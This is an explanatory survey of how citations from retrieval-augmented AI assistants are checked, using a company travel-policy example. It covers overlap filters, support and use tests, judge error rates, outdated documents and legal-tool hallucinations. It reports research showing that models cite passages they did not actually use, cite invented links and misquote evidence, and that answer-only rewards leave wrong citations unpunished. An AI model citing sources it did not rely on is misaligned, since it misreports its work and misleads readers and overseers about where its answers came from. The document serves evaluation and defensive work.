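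The main test used two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and about 500 questions from the pilot. For each question, experts had named one or more "gold" documents that were sufficient to answer it.

| Method | Cites a gold document (8B) | Cites a gold document (70B) | Has an invented link (8B) | Has an invented link (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | 52% | 73% | 31% | 18% |
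| Inline citation after every sentence | 47% | 71% | 54% | 23% |
| EvidenT | 77% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring a citation after every sentence led to more invented links, perhaps because the models had to cite something even when they had no suitable source. With EvidenT, none of about 500 answers contained an invented link, which is strong evidence that the true rate is at most about 0.6%.

### How a wrong figure passes the check

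Suppose the 2026 policy contains the sentence "The limit for a hotel in Berlin is 150 euros a night", and the model copies it with 180 in place of 150. The 12-word sentence contains eight five-word sequences, and the wrong figure, the ninth word, appears in four of them. The other four match the policy, so the overlap is 4/8, or 0.5. The software therefore cuts the passage down to "The limit for a hotel in Berlin is", removing the wrong figure.

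Suppose the policy reads "For a hotel in Berlin the nightly limit in euros is 150", and the model again writes 180. This sentence also has 12 words, but the figure comes last and appears in only one of the eight sequences, so the overlap is 7/8, or 0.875. The passage is kept, and the error reaches the model that writes the answer.

A single wrong word can affect at most five sequences. A 21-word passage has 17 sequences, so at least 12 still match, an overlap of at least 0.71. One wrong figure will therefore pass anywhere in a passage of 21 words or more if the rest is copied correctly. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would catch more errors, but in Kabra and colleagues' tests it also reduced the share of passages that survived from 91% to 81%. A more targeted fix would be a separate rule that every number in a passage must appear in the matching part of the document.

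The software can also miss a wrong citation when two files are nearly identical. If the model copies the 2024 clause correctly but gives the address of the 2026 policy, the two texts may share enough words to put the overlap well above 0, in which case the software never looks for the right document.

### What EvidenT's results measure

The 93% is the share of answers that cite at least one gold document, so it is weak evidence that each sentence has the right source. An answer with one good link and four irrelevant ones counts as a success. The measure can also fail a well-sourced answer if the only document it cites is valid but missing from the experts' list, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are incomplete.

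Kabra and colleagues also measured how much of the output appears word for word in the cited documents. With the larger model, 98% of EvidenT's ten-word sequences did, compared with 32% for inline citation. Because only exact copying counts, a good paraphrase scores badly and an outdated clause can score perfectly. For EvidenT, they also gathered the extracted passages for this comparison, so text that had already passed the filter may have raised the score.

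The pipeline, as described, does not check the final answer. The last step only tidies the formatting, removes repeated links and standardises product names. If the model misstates a correct passage, the reader has to catch the error.

Bloomberg later deployed the system to more than 200 employees for five months. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of helpfulness were 28% better in relative terms than for the earlier type of assistant. Without the starting rate, it is unclear whether this means a rise from, for example, 50% to 64% or 70% to 90%. Ratings of relevance improved by 19% over the period, and 90% of users kept using the assistant. Kabra and colleagues warn that these are not causal estimates, because the quality of the search, the interface and the mix of users also affect ratings. People found the assistant useful, but the deployment does not show how much the citation check contributed.

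### Author labels can change the citation

A model's choice of source can depend on a document's stated authorship as well as its content. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave three models questions, each with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. Stating in the prompt whether a human or a language model had written each document changed citation quality by 3 to 18%.

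The models favoured documents labelled as human-written. In one comparison, only the labels changed. Llama 3's citations were correct 57% of the time when the right document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, and 46% of the time when the labels were reversed. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the labels, with 69% and 66% correct. The effect also appeared when Abolghasemi replaced the word "human" with people's names.

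These models were already old when the experiment was first published, in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), but source labels still affect newer ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models documents that contradicted each other and found that the stated source affected which version they accepted, with a consistent ranking of sources by credibility.

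In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in identical texts whose filenames named different authors. For 90 texts written by AI, all three models gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower, out of 10, when the filename named a chatbot than when it named a person. For four texts that Popov had written, Claude gave higher marks when the filename named a chatbot. The label changed the mark for a single text by up to 0.85 points.

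Neither of the newer studies measured citations, so it is unclear whether author labels still affect which documents current models cite. The effect may also depend on how the model receives the file. In a small trial with one text, Claude gave a higher mark when the prompt included a filename containing "Claude", but a slightly lower one when it opened the file itself. A firm that adds authors or departments to its passages can check whether the labels affect citations by swapping them and comparing the results.

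## Testing a citation: does the passage support the sentence, and did the model use it?

A support test checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence, and anyone who has both texts can run it. A use test checks whether the model relied on that passage when it wrote the sentence. This requires rerunning or inspecting the system, because the answer looks the same either way.

### Checking claims against passages

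One sentence can contain several facts, and a passage may support only some of them. Many evaluations therefore split an answer into claims, short statements that each contain one fact. A language model usually splits the answer and, as in LAQuer, rewrites each claim as a complete statement. A judge then checks whether the cited passage entails each claim.

The judge can be a person, a small entailment model trained on pairs of texts, or a large language model with written instructions. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) suggested that judges ask whether they could accurately put "according to the citation" in front of the statement. Its judges graded each whole sentence as having full, partial or no support.

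A passage can be on the right topic and still not support the sentence that cites it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook page covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

### Citation recall and precision

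Evaluators usually summarise the verdicts in two numbers. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Suppose the employee asks what the firm pays for a hotel in Berlin and how to claim it, and the assistant replies with four sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Cited passage | Support |
|---|---|---|
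| 1. The limit for a hotel in Berlin is 150 euros a night. | 2026 travel policy | Full |
| | 2024 travel policy | None: it gives 180 euros |
| 2. The limit covers breakfast and parking. | 2026 travel policy | Partial: it mentions only breakfast |
| 3. Employees must submit receipts within 30 days. | Expenses guide | Full |
| | Staff handbook | Full |
| 4. The firm usually pays within a week. | No citation | None |

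Counting only full support:

recall = 2 supported sentences / 4 sentences = 50%

precision = 3 supporting citations / 5 citations = 60%

The uncited fourth sentence lowers only recall, while the link to the 2024 policy lowers only precision. If an assistant's only citation were the 2026 policy for the first sentence, its precision would be 100% but its recall would be 25%.

Thakur and colleagues give half a point for partial support. Precision in the example then rises to 3.5 / 5, or 70%. Recall rises to 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%, if the best citation counts for each sentence. To save money, they judged only the first citation of each sentence. In the example, that would leave out the 2024 policy and the handbook and give a precision of 2.5 / 3, or 83%, so the one plainly bad citation would be missed.

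Neither number reflects how important a sentence is. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that was asked how long the character Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. It cited three documents for the novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for the answer, "three months". If the citations for the title are correct, they raise the precision score without helping the reader check the answer.

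### How often the checkers err

Thakur and colleagues compared how human judges and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded whether passages supported sentences in answers that 45 systems had submitted to TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. They gave the same grade to 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Given how often each used the three grades, they would have agreed on about 34% by chance. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the human judges.

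On another set of questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the grade may have helped them catch their own mistakes, or they may have deferred to it.

The human judges were not always right. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 disputed pairs to another person, who agreed with GPT-4o on about half and with the first human judge on about a third. Some human judges missed a fact in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or gave partial credit to a passage that shared only the sentence's theme. It could easily give such credit to the 2024 policy, which has the right city but the wrong price.

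GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 systems in a similar order. A model may therefore be good enough to choose between two assistants even if its judgement of a single citation is doubtful.

More recent models err mostly by being too strict. Leung and colleagues built a report with 624 claim-citation pairs, falsified many of the claims, and asked eight models which citations supported their claims. The models caught about 86% of the subtlest falsifications and nearly all of the crudest. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The more expensive models were not measurably better at judging support, as the differences between the eight models were within the margin of error. The test used only one report, so the rates could differ for a firm's policies.

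Errors of this size can distort an audit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 citations in a firm's answers are sound, and a checker wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones and catches 90% of the bad ones. It passes 720 sound citations and 10 bad ones, so the assistant seems to cite correctly 73% of the time instead of 90%. Of the 270 citations the checker rejects, 180 are sound. A firm can estimate this distortion by having careful people grade a sample of the same citations.

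Legal citations are a harder test. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 5.4%, but found only 54% of the hard cases. GPT-4o found 80% but had a false-alarm rate of 51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balance, finding 83% with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

A checker also needs access to the source. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented rulings, and weaker models found about half. No model could reliably detect wrong page references, because the page numbers of many cases appear only in paid databases. A checker for a company assistant likewise needs permission to read every file the assistant can cite.

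### How often current models cite without support

Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The studies closest to a company assistant give the model a fixed set of documents.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes an entry to a contest whose organisers supply ten scientific papers with each question. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the full text of all ten, while Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, received only excerpts selected by a search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then split the answers into claims and checked each claim once against the cited papers and once against all ten.

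| Model that wrote the answers | Claims supported by the cited papers | Claims supported by any of the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.1% | 74.1% |

By this measure, 58% of GPT-5.5's claims and 47% of Claude's had no support in the papers cited. The choice of papers was not the main problem, since 90% of the papers GPT-5.5 cited and all of those Claude cited were relevant to the question, according to the organisers' own list.

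The true rates are probably less bad. Michaels and Johnson used a single judge they had not calibrated against people, and Leung and colleagues' results suggest that such judges reject many sound citations. The prompt also asked the models to combine findings across papers, which makes support harder to recognise than in a near-quotation. Gemma scored higher, but its answers addressed the questions less well. Michaels and Johnson tried to improve on Gemma's score by filtering out weak excerpts beforehand and unsupported citations afterwards, but the gain, to 75.8%, was too small to distinguish from chance over 47 questions.

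*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) used a simpler check. Eight models answered 100 questions about scientific papers and had to back their claims with quotations, which software then looked for in the paper. It found 83% of GPT-5.4's quotations, 81% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 70% of those from gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the eight. Some of the missing quotations may be genuine text that was garbled when it was extracted from a PDF, although the check allowed for the usual faults. A genuine quotation can also fail to support the sentence beside it, so these figures don't measure support directly.

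The answers in ResearchQA were nearly always right, averaging between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Models can evidently answer correctly and still misquote the evidence. They did worse when a question rested on a false premise, such as asking about the placebo group in a study that had none. Depending on the model, between 48% and 87% of responses to such questions contained no invented quotations. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 23 questions, so the gaps between models are uncertain.

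Short factual questions seem to be easier. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models passages, some of them irrelevant, and questions that required combining two or more facts. A judge model decided whether the reasoning was consistent and based on the cited passages. GPT-5-mini passed 83% of the time on the hardest of three question sets and 96% on the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed between 78% and 94%. A question about a hotel limit is more like these questions than like a synthesis of ten scientific papers.

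Results from web search look worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had models write research reports from the web. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, from 79% with two uses of the search tools to 17% with 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

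Onweller and colleagues' method may exaggerate the problem. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not the model drew on the source for them. They also did not test company files, but the decline is still a reason to check citations separately for assistants that search a firm's files over many rounds.

### Citing a passage that the model did not use

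Michaels and Johnson conclude that the leading models wrote mostly from what they had learned in training. They may well be right, but a support test can't show where a sentence came from. A model might produce an unsupported sentence by misreading the cited paper, or a fully supported one from memory.

Wallat and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A citation of a document for a statement is faithful if:

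1. the document is among those the model retrieved;
2. the document supports the statement;
3. the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Citation correctness covers only whether the passage supports the sentence, not whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife.

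A model that takes the answer from document 1 and cites it meets all three conditions. Another model may produce the answer from its training, then cite document 1 because it matches. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as in the first case. A third model may also answer from its training but cite document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", which is post-rationalisation with a wrong citation.

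The definition suggests two experiments. The first is to change the relevant fact in the cited document, which should make the model change its answer or draw on something else. The second is to add irrelevant text elsewhere. If the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Wallat and colleagues ran the second experiment on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents.

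Command R+ answered real users' questions from five short Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different passage. They then ran the model again to see whether it would cite that passage for the phrase. It did so 57% of the time for passages that the search had returned but the first answer hadn't cited, 55% for passages that the first answer had cited for something else, and 12% for random passages.

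Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure is the share of planted passages that attracted a citation in the variant with the highest rate. It shows how readily a stray phrase can attract a citation, not how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also excludes the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the phrase did not reappear in the answer, and including them would reduce it to about 36% to 40%. Because Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, it may sometimes have kept the right source and added the wrong one.

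### Four planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with stricter rules in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and about 500 questions from each of four public datasets.

1. The model receives a question and five passages. It must end every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software takes one sentence of the answer and picks the four consecutive words with the most letters. It adds them to the end of a passage that the search returned but the answer did not cite. The passage that the model cited originally stays in the prompt.
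3. The model answers again. Software finds the sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

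A citation might also move for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control, which uses the same prompt without them:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For passages chosen because the first answer didn't cite them, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and Khan and Bhuyan set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt, so it leaves the passage uncited again. The planted words therefore account for all of the ordinary model's rates, shown in the first column of figures below. The other three columns show agents that other researchers trained from the same model.

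| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

With the ordinary model, the planted words moved about one citation in seven on two of the three Wikipedia datasets, one in 11 on the third and one in 35 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth has longer answers and a different kind of text, so Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate. A firm can't assume that any of these figures will hold for its own files.

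### Why some raw rates are meaningless

The control matters most in another version of the experiment, in which Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They first counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer and found rates of 79% to 90%, which looks like widespread post-rationalisation.

Without the planted words, however, the rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the first answer cited, and an identical prompt produces identical citations. The planted words lowered the passage's citation rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, presumably because any change to a prompt can alter the answer a little. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the planted words had a real effect of 11 to 20 points. Three of the four datasets had too few questions of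 this kind for a precise estimate.

The control for random passages required new runs because swapping in a passage from another question changes the prompt in two ways. Without planted words, the models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs, so the planted words accounted for most of the raw rate.

Wallat and colleagues' 57% is much higher than Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0% on the same kind of question. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the 57% comes from passages that the first answer had not cited, where the control should be close to zero. Leaving out reruns without the phrase explains part of the gap. The rest may come from the different model, the shorter phrases or the freedom to cite several sources at once.

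### Training for correct answers does not fix citations

The three agents in the table were trained to search using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Their reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan asked whether such training also leads a model to cite the passages it uses.

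The experiment showed no sign of improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the original model on any dataset. R-Search had higher rates on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a small improvement remains possible. This result makes sense because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong source still receives the full reward.

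The comparison has limits. Khan and Bhuyan gave all the models the same five passages, so the agents could not search as they had been trained to. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again, while the original model declined 37%. All four models come from the same family and have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial assistants. Size alone may not solve the problem, since Command R+ is about 15 times larger and had a higher rate, but nobody has run the controlled test on the leading models of 2026.

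Rewarding good citations directly looks more promising. Liu and colleagues trained another version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, rewarding it for correct answers, for naming the right documents, and for reasoning that a judge model found well grounded. On their hardest question set, the share of responses that passed the judge's check rose from 58% to 84%, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 36% to 53%. The judge's check measures consistency and support, so the model may have learned to present its evidence better without relying on it more. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training and penalising the model whenever a citation follows the planted words.

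### What the planted words can prove

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the prompt, which told the model to answer using only the passages. After the planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer. They did not check by hand how often this alternative interpretation fits.

Obedience doesn't explain the Heath Ledger case very well. "Heath Ledger plays the" is an unfinished sentence at the end of a cartoon summary, and it doesn't name his role or the film. A careful judge would probably fail the new citation for lack of support alone, and the better source was still in the prompt. Obedience would be more plausible with a short, self-contained fact. If the four planted words were "150 euros a night" at the end of a hotel policy, a reader might accept them as evidence.

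The test also cannot establish whether an answer came from the passage it cites. A citation that moves shows that matching words can determine where the model places it, but the first answer may still have come from the cited passage. A model whose citations never move could be answering from memory and choosing its sources carefully. The rates therefore measure only one symptom of post-rationalisation, and the total amount could be higher or lower.

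### When the model ignores the top search result

A more direct approach is to measure how much each document influences the answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A document's Shapley value is the change in the answer's probability when that document is added to a selection of the others, averaged over the possible selections.

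In the earlier example, the assistant answers 180 euros with a probability of 60% when it has both travel policies, 95% with only the 2024 policy and 2% with only the 2026 policy. Suppose the probability is 5% with neither. Adding the 2024 policy raises the probability by 90 points when the prompt contains neither policy, and by 58 points when it contains the 2026 policy. The Shapley value of the 2024 policy is the average of these, 74 points. The same calculation gives −19 points for the 2026 policy. The two values add up to 55 points, the difference between having both policies and having neither.

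Ten documents allow 1,024 different selections, so Randl and colleagues ran up to 100 per question and estimated the values from those. They applied the method to each word of the answer and added up the results. The experiment combined two embedding searches with three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 400 questions from three datasets. They then counted two kinds of mismatch between the search and the model:

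| Dataset | Top search result not among the model's three most influential documents | Most influential document not among the top three search results |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 40.5–77.5% | 31.5–83.0% |
| TREC CAsT | 32.0–47.0% | 30.0–48.0% |
| QAMPARI | 16.0–41.0% | 15.0–44.0% |

If a document's influence were unrelated to its search rank, the figure in the first column would be 70%. Two of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, exceeded that on PopQA with both searches. On this dataset, the search ranking did not predict which documents those two models used.

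Randl and colleagues call the first mismatch "wasted retrieval" and the second "noise distraction", but these names assume that the search ranked the documents well. A model that ignores an irrelevant top result and relies on the fifth, which contains the answer, is working correctly. Still, a mismatch does seem to be a bad sign on average. Among answers that contained the correct fact, close agreement between search and model was more than twice as common as its absence on PopQA, and more than four times as common on QAMPARI. This doesn't show that one causes the other, since an easy question may lead both search and model to the right document.

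The passages in this study were short, averaging 50 to 90 words, and the models are small and no longer new. Randl and colleagues also measured influence, not citations. But their results are a reason to be wary of assistants that list the top search results as sources, because the model may have made little use of the first one.

### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

For an employee booking a room, a citation is good enough if the policy is current and gives the limit, even if the model guessed the figure and found the policy afterwards. People often work the same way. A lawyer may remember a rule and then look up the statute to cite, and nobody objects as long as the statute contains the rule.

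Wallat and colleagues argue that a supporting passage is not enough in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and readers can't easily judge whether a passage supports the answer. An unfaithful citation, meaning one to a document the model didn't use for its answer, may then lead readers to trust the model's process more than they should. This argument has some force, but knowing that a model used a document only partly replaces checking support, because models also misread documents they use.

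People who run the system have more reason to test whether the model used the passage, because they need to predict how it will behave when the files change. Suppose the firm's parental leave policy repeats the national law, which the model learned in training. The assistant gives the right answer and cites the policy. The citation passes every support test, whether the assistant took the answer from the policy or recalled the law and then looked for a suitable file. If the firm then makes its policy more generous, an assistant that reads the policy will give the new entitlement, but one that recalls the law will give the old one, possibly with a link to the new policy.

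The risk that the model cites a passage it did not use is greatest where a firm's rules overlap with public knowledge, as with tax, employment law or common software. The risk is smaller for an arbitrary figure such as the hotel limit of 180, although the model can still take the figure from one file and cite another.

A firm can test for this problem with the first of Wallat and colleagues' two experiments. In a test copy of its files, it changes the limit in the 2026 policy from 150 to 163 euros, updates the index and asks the question again. If the assistant still answers 150 and cites the 2026 policy, the figure came from somewhere else, such as a forgotten copy of the policy or an earlier message in the conversation. If it answers 163, the model used the file this time. The firm would need to repeat the test with other questions, especially those the model could answer without any files.

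## What a match does and does not show about accuracy

An answer can pass a support test and a use test and still be wrong. If an assistant takes the 180-euro limit from the 2024 travel policy and cites that policy, the citation is correct and faithful, but the limit is out of date.

An answer can have a source, be accurate, do both or do neither:

| | The answer is accurate | The answer is wrong |
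|---|---|---|
| A source matches | "The limit is 150 euros", cited to the 2026 policy | "The limit is 180 euros", cited to the 2024 policy |
| No source matches | "Berlin charges a tax on hotel stays", which the model learned in training and no company file mentions | "The limit is 170 euros", which the model made up |

Looking for a source exposes the invented 170. It doesn't expose the 180, and it casts doubt on the true statement about the tax.

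### Outdated and mistaken documents

Models often fail to correct for an outdated file, even when they also have the current one. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the newest information. Each model received one current passage and two irrelevant ones, and in a second condition it also received an outdated passage.

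| Model | Right answers, without and with the outdated passage | Wrong answers, without and with the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% → 81% | 4% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% → 69% | 5% → 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% → 54% | 4% → 20% |

In the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer. Adding another irrelevant passage, rather than an outdated one, made little difference, so the old facts caused the damage, not the extra text. Putting the newest passage first raised Llama 70B's share of right answers to 88% but cut Qwen's to 41%. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search returned only outdated text, but more often said they didn't know when they had no useful text.

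Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which official advice or rules had changed. One outdated document made a Qwen model wrong on 37% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents, and a Llama model wrong on 30%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

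An outdated file is probably more likely to lead to a wrong answer about an organisation's hotel spending limit than to wrong medical advice, because the model has no information from training to check the limit against.

Giving models the date of a question is not enough to stop them from repeating outdated advice. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document and question twice, once with a date when the advice was still valid and once with a date when it no longer was. The models adjusted their answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

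Adding a note such as "valid until 31 December 2025, replaced by the 2026 policy" takes little effort and may help a model more than the year in the title. The note has to accompany every passage taken from the policy.

A document can also be wrong from the start. If an intranet page summarising the new travel rules has the limit mistyped as 105 euros, an assistant that quotes the page accurately will repeat the error.

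### Conflicting versions

Two documents can disagree even when both appear to be in force. *Policy Central* (2026) describes software that looks for such conflicts in a police department's policies. The software found one section that required two hours of refresher training a year and another that required four. An assistant could give either figure, cite the matching section, and pass a test of whether the source supports the answer.

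Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of retrieved passages sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. They don't require that answer to be true, because a system has to judge sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer. Under this definition, the 2024 policy alone is sufficient for the Berlin question, although it leads to the wrong figure. If the search adds the 2026 clause but neither clause shows a date, the passages contradict each other and become insufficient, even though they now include the right figure. A sufficiency check can therefore warn of a conflict only if the search finds both of the conflicting passages.

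Current models have trouble with conflicts in simulated company files. In the test by Lee and colleagues, employees correct figures in chats and emails while older records stay unchanged. With 10 retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 36% of questions about conflicting sources and 33% of questions about how a value had changed over time. With 50 records, it reached 55% and 56%. Much of the failure came from the search, which found only 57% of the necessary records even when it returned 50. But the same model answered 78% of simple look-up questions correctly with 50 records, so conflicts seem to add further difficulty.

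In one case, a team had moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the previous deadline, it gave the new one.

Sun and colleagues obtained better results with GPT-5.4, which correctly answered 12 to 18 (60% to 90%) of their questions about contradictory documents, depending on the search method. However, they had only 20 such questions.

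A firm can also look for conflicts between its documents before anyone asks a question. *GVD* (Sediqin and Thoppanahalli, 2026) describes a system that groups versions of the same document, compares their rules and sends important changes to a person for review. On 120 company documents, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for grouping the versions and 0.94 for identifying how their rules related. It runs without a large language model, so a firm could afford to check every new file.

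### The right document, wrongly applied

An answer can mislead even when it cites the policy in force. Suppose the 2026 policy sets a Berlin limit of 150 euros a night and, two paragraphs later, raises it to 220 during trade fairs. An employee going to a trade fair there asks for the Berlin limit, and the assistant answers 150. The cited clause supports that figure, but the limit for the employee's trip is 220. If the software split the policy between the two clauses, the model may never have received the exception.

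A rule can also be the wrong one for the person or the date. A freelancer may get the answer 150, correctly cited, although the policy covers only employees. An employee claiming for a hotel stay in November 2025 needs the 2024 policy, so the right answer for that claim is 180, not 150. Always using the newest file would give the wrong answer here.

Other mistakes come from combining documents. Suppose a travel policy allows 150 euros a night, and another policy lets employees bring a partner on long trips. The assistant concludes that a couple may spend 300 euros a night. Both premises are in the documents, but the conclusion is not, and the firm may well pay for only one person. A checker that tests the two premises separately will find nothing wrong. A checker can also reject a sound conclusion because no single passage contains it.

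### Real citations to the wrong law

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found many of these errors in commercial tools for lawyers. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't pick questions to suit their results. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to GPT-4 and to three products that search legal databases. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. A new grader agreed with the original grade on 85% of a sample of 48.

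The experts counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

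All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no database to search. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but this was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from an earlier case as current law and cited the later case that had overturned it. That is like telling an employee that the limit is 180 euros and linking to the memo that abolished it. The memo probably mentions 180, so a reader who only looks for the figure would find it.

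Other answers attributed one side's argument to the court, or stated the opposite of what the court decided. A reader needs some legal knowledge to notice such errors, even with the case open.

These rates describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since. The types of error remain relevant to company assistants, because a firm's files also contain drafts, unadopted proposals and rules that have since been replaced.

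### Can a second model spot a replaced document?

Some systems have another model check each answer, sometimes using a record of which documents have replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with RFCs, the technical documents that define how the internet works. The publisher keeps an index of which RFC has replaced which, so the correct answers were known.

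For each of 48 cases in which a new RFC had replaced an old one, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old RFC. They showed four models the answer along with the titles, dates and summaries of both RFCs. With a correct record of the replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, though simple software could do the same by looking up each citation in the record. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced RFCs as still in force.

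| Checking model | Caught from the two texts alone | Caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The models usually failed to flag a citation to an outdated document if the record listed that document as current, even when they were also given its replacement. When warned that the record was incomplete, all but Gemma caught most of the outdated citations that the record had caused them to miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about RFCs that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced.

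The first column is encouraging, but a company assistant may do worse, because its checker can compare the two policies only if the search finds both. The second column is a reason to keep any register of policies complete, because the register may do more harm than good if nobody has marked the 2024 policy as replaced.

### Five copies of one error

An assistant might find the figure of 180 euros in the 2024 policy, a slide for new staff, a list of common questions, a team's wiki and a manager's email. These five matches may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the figure in all four later documents may come from the policy.

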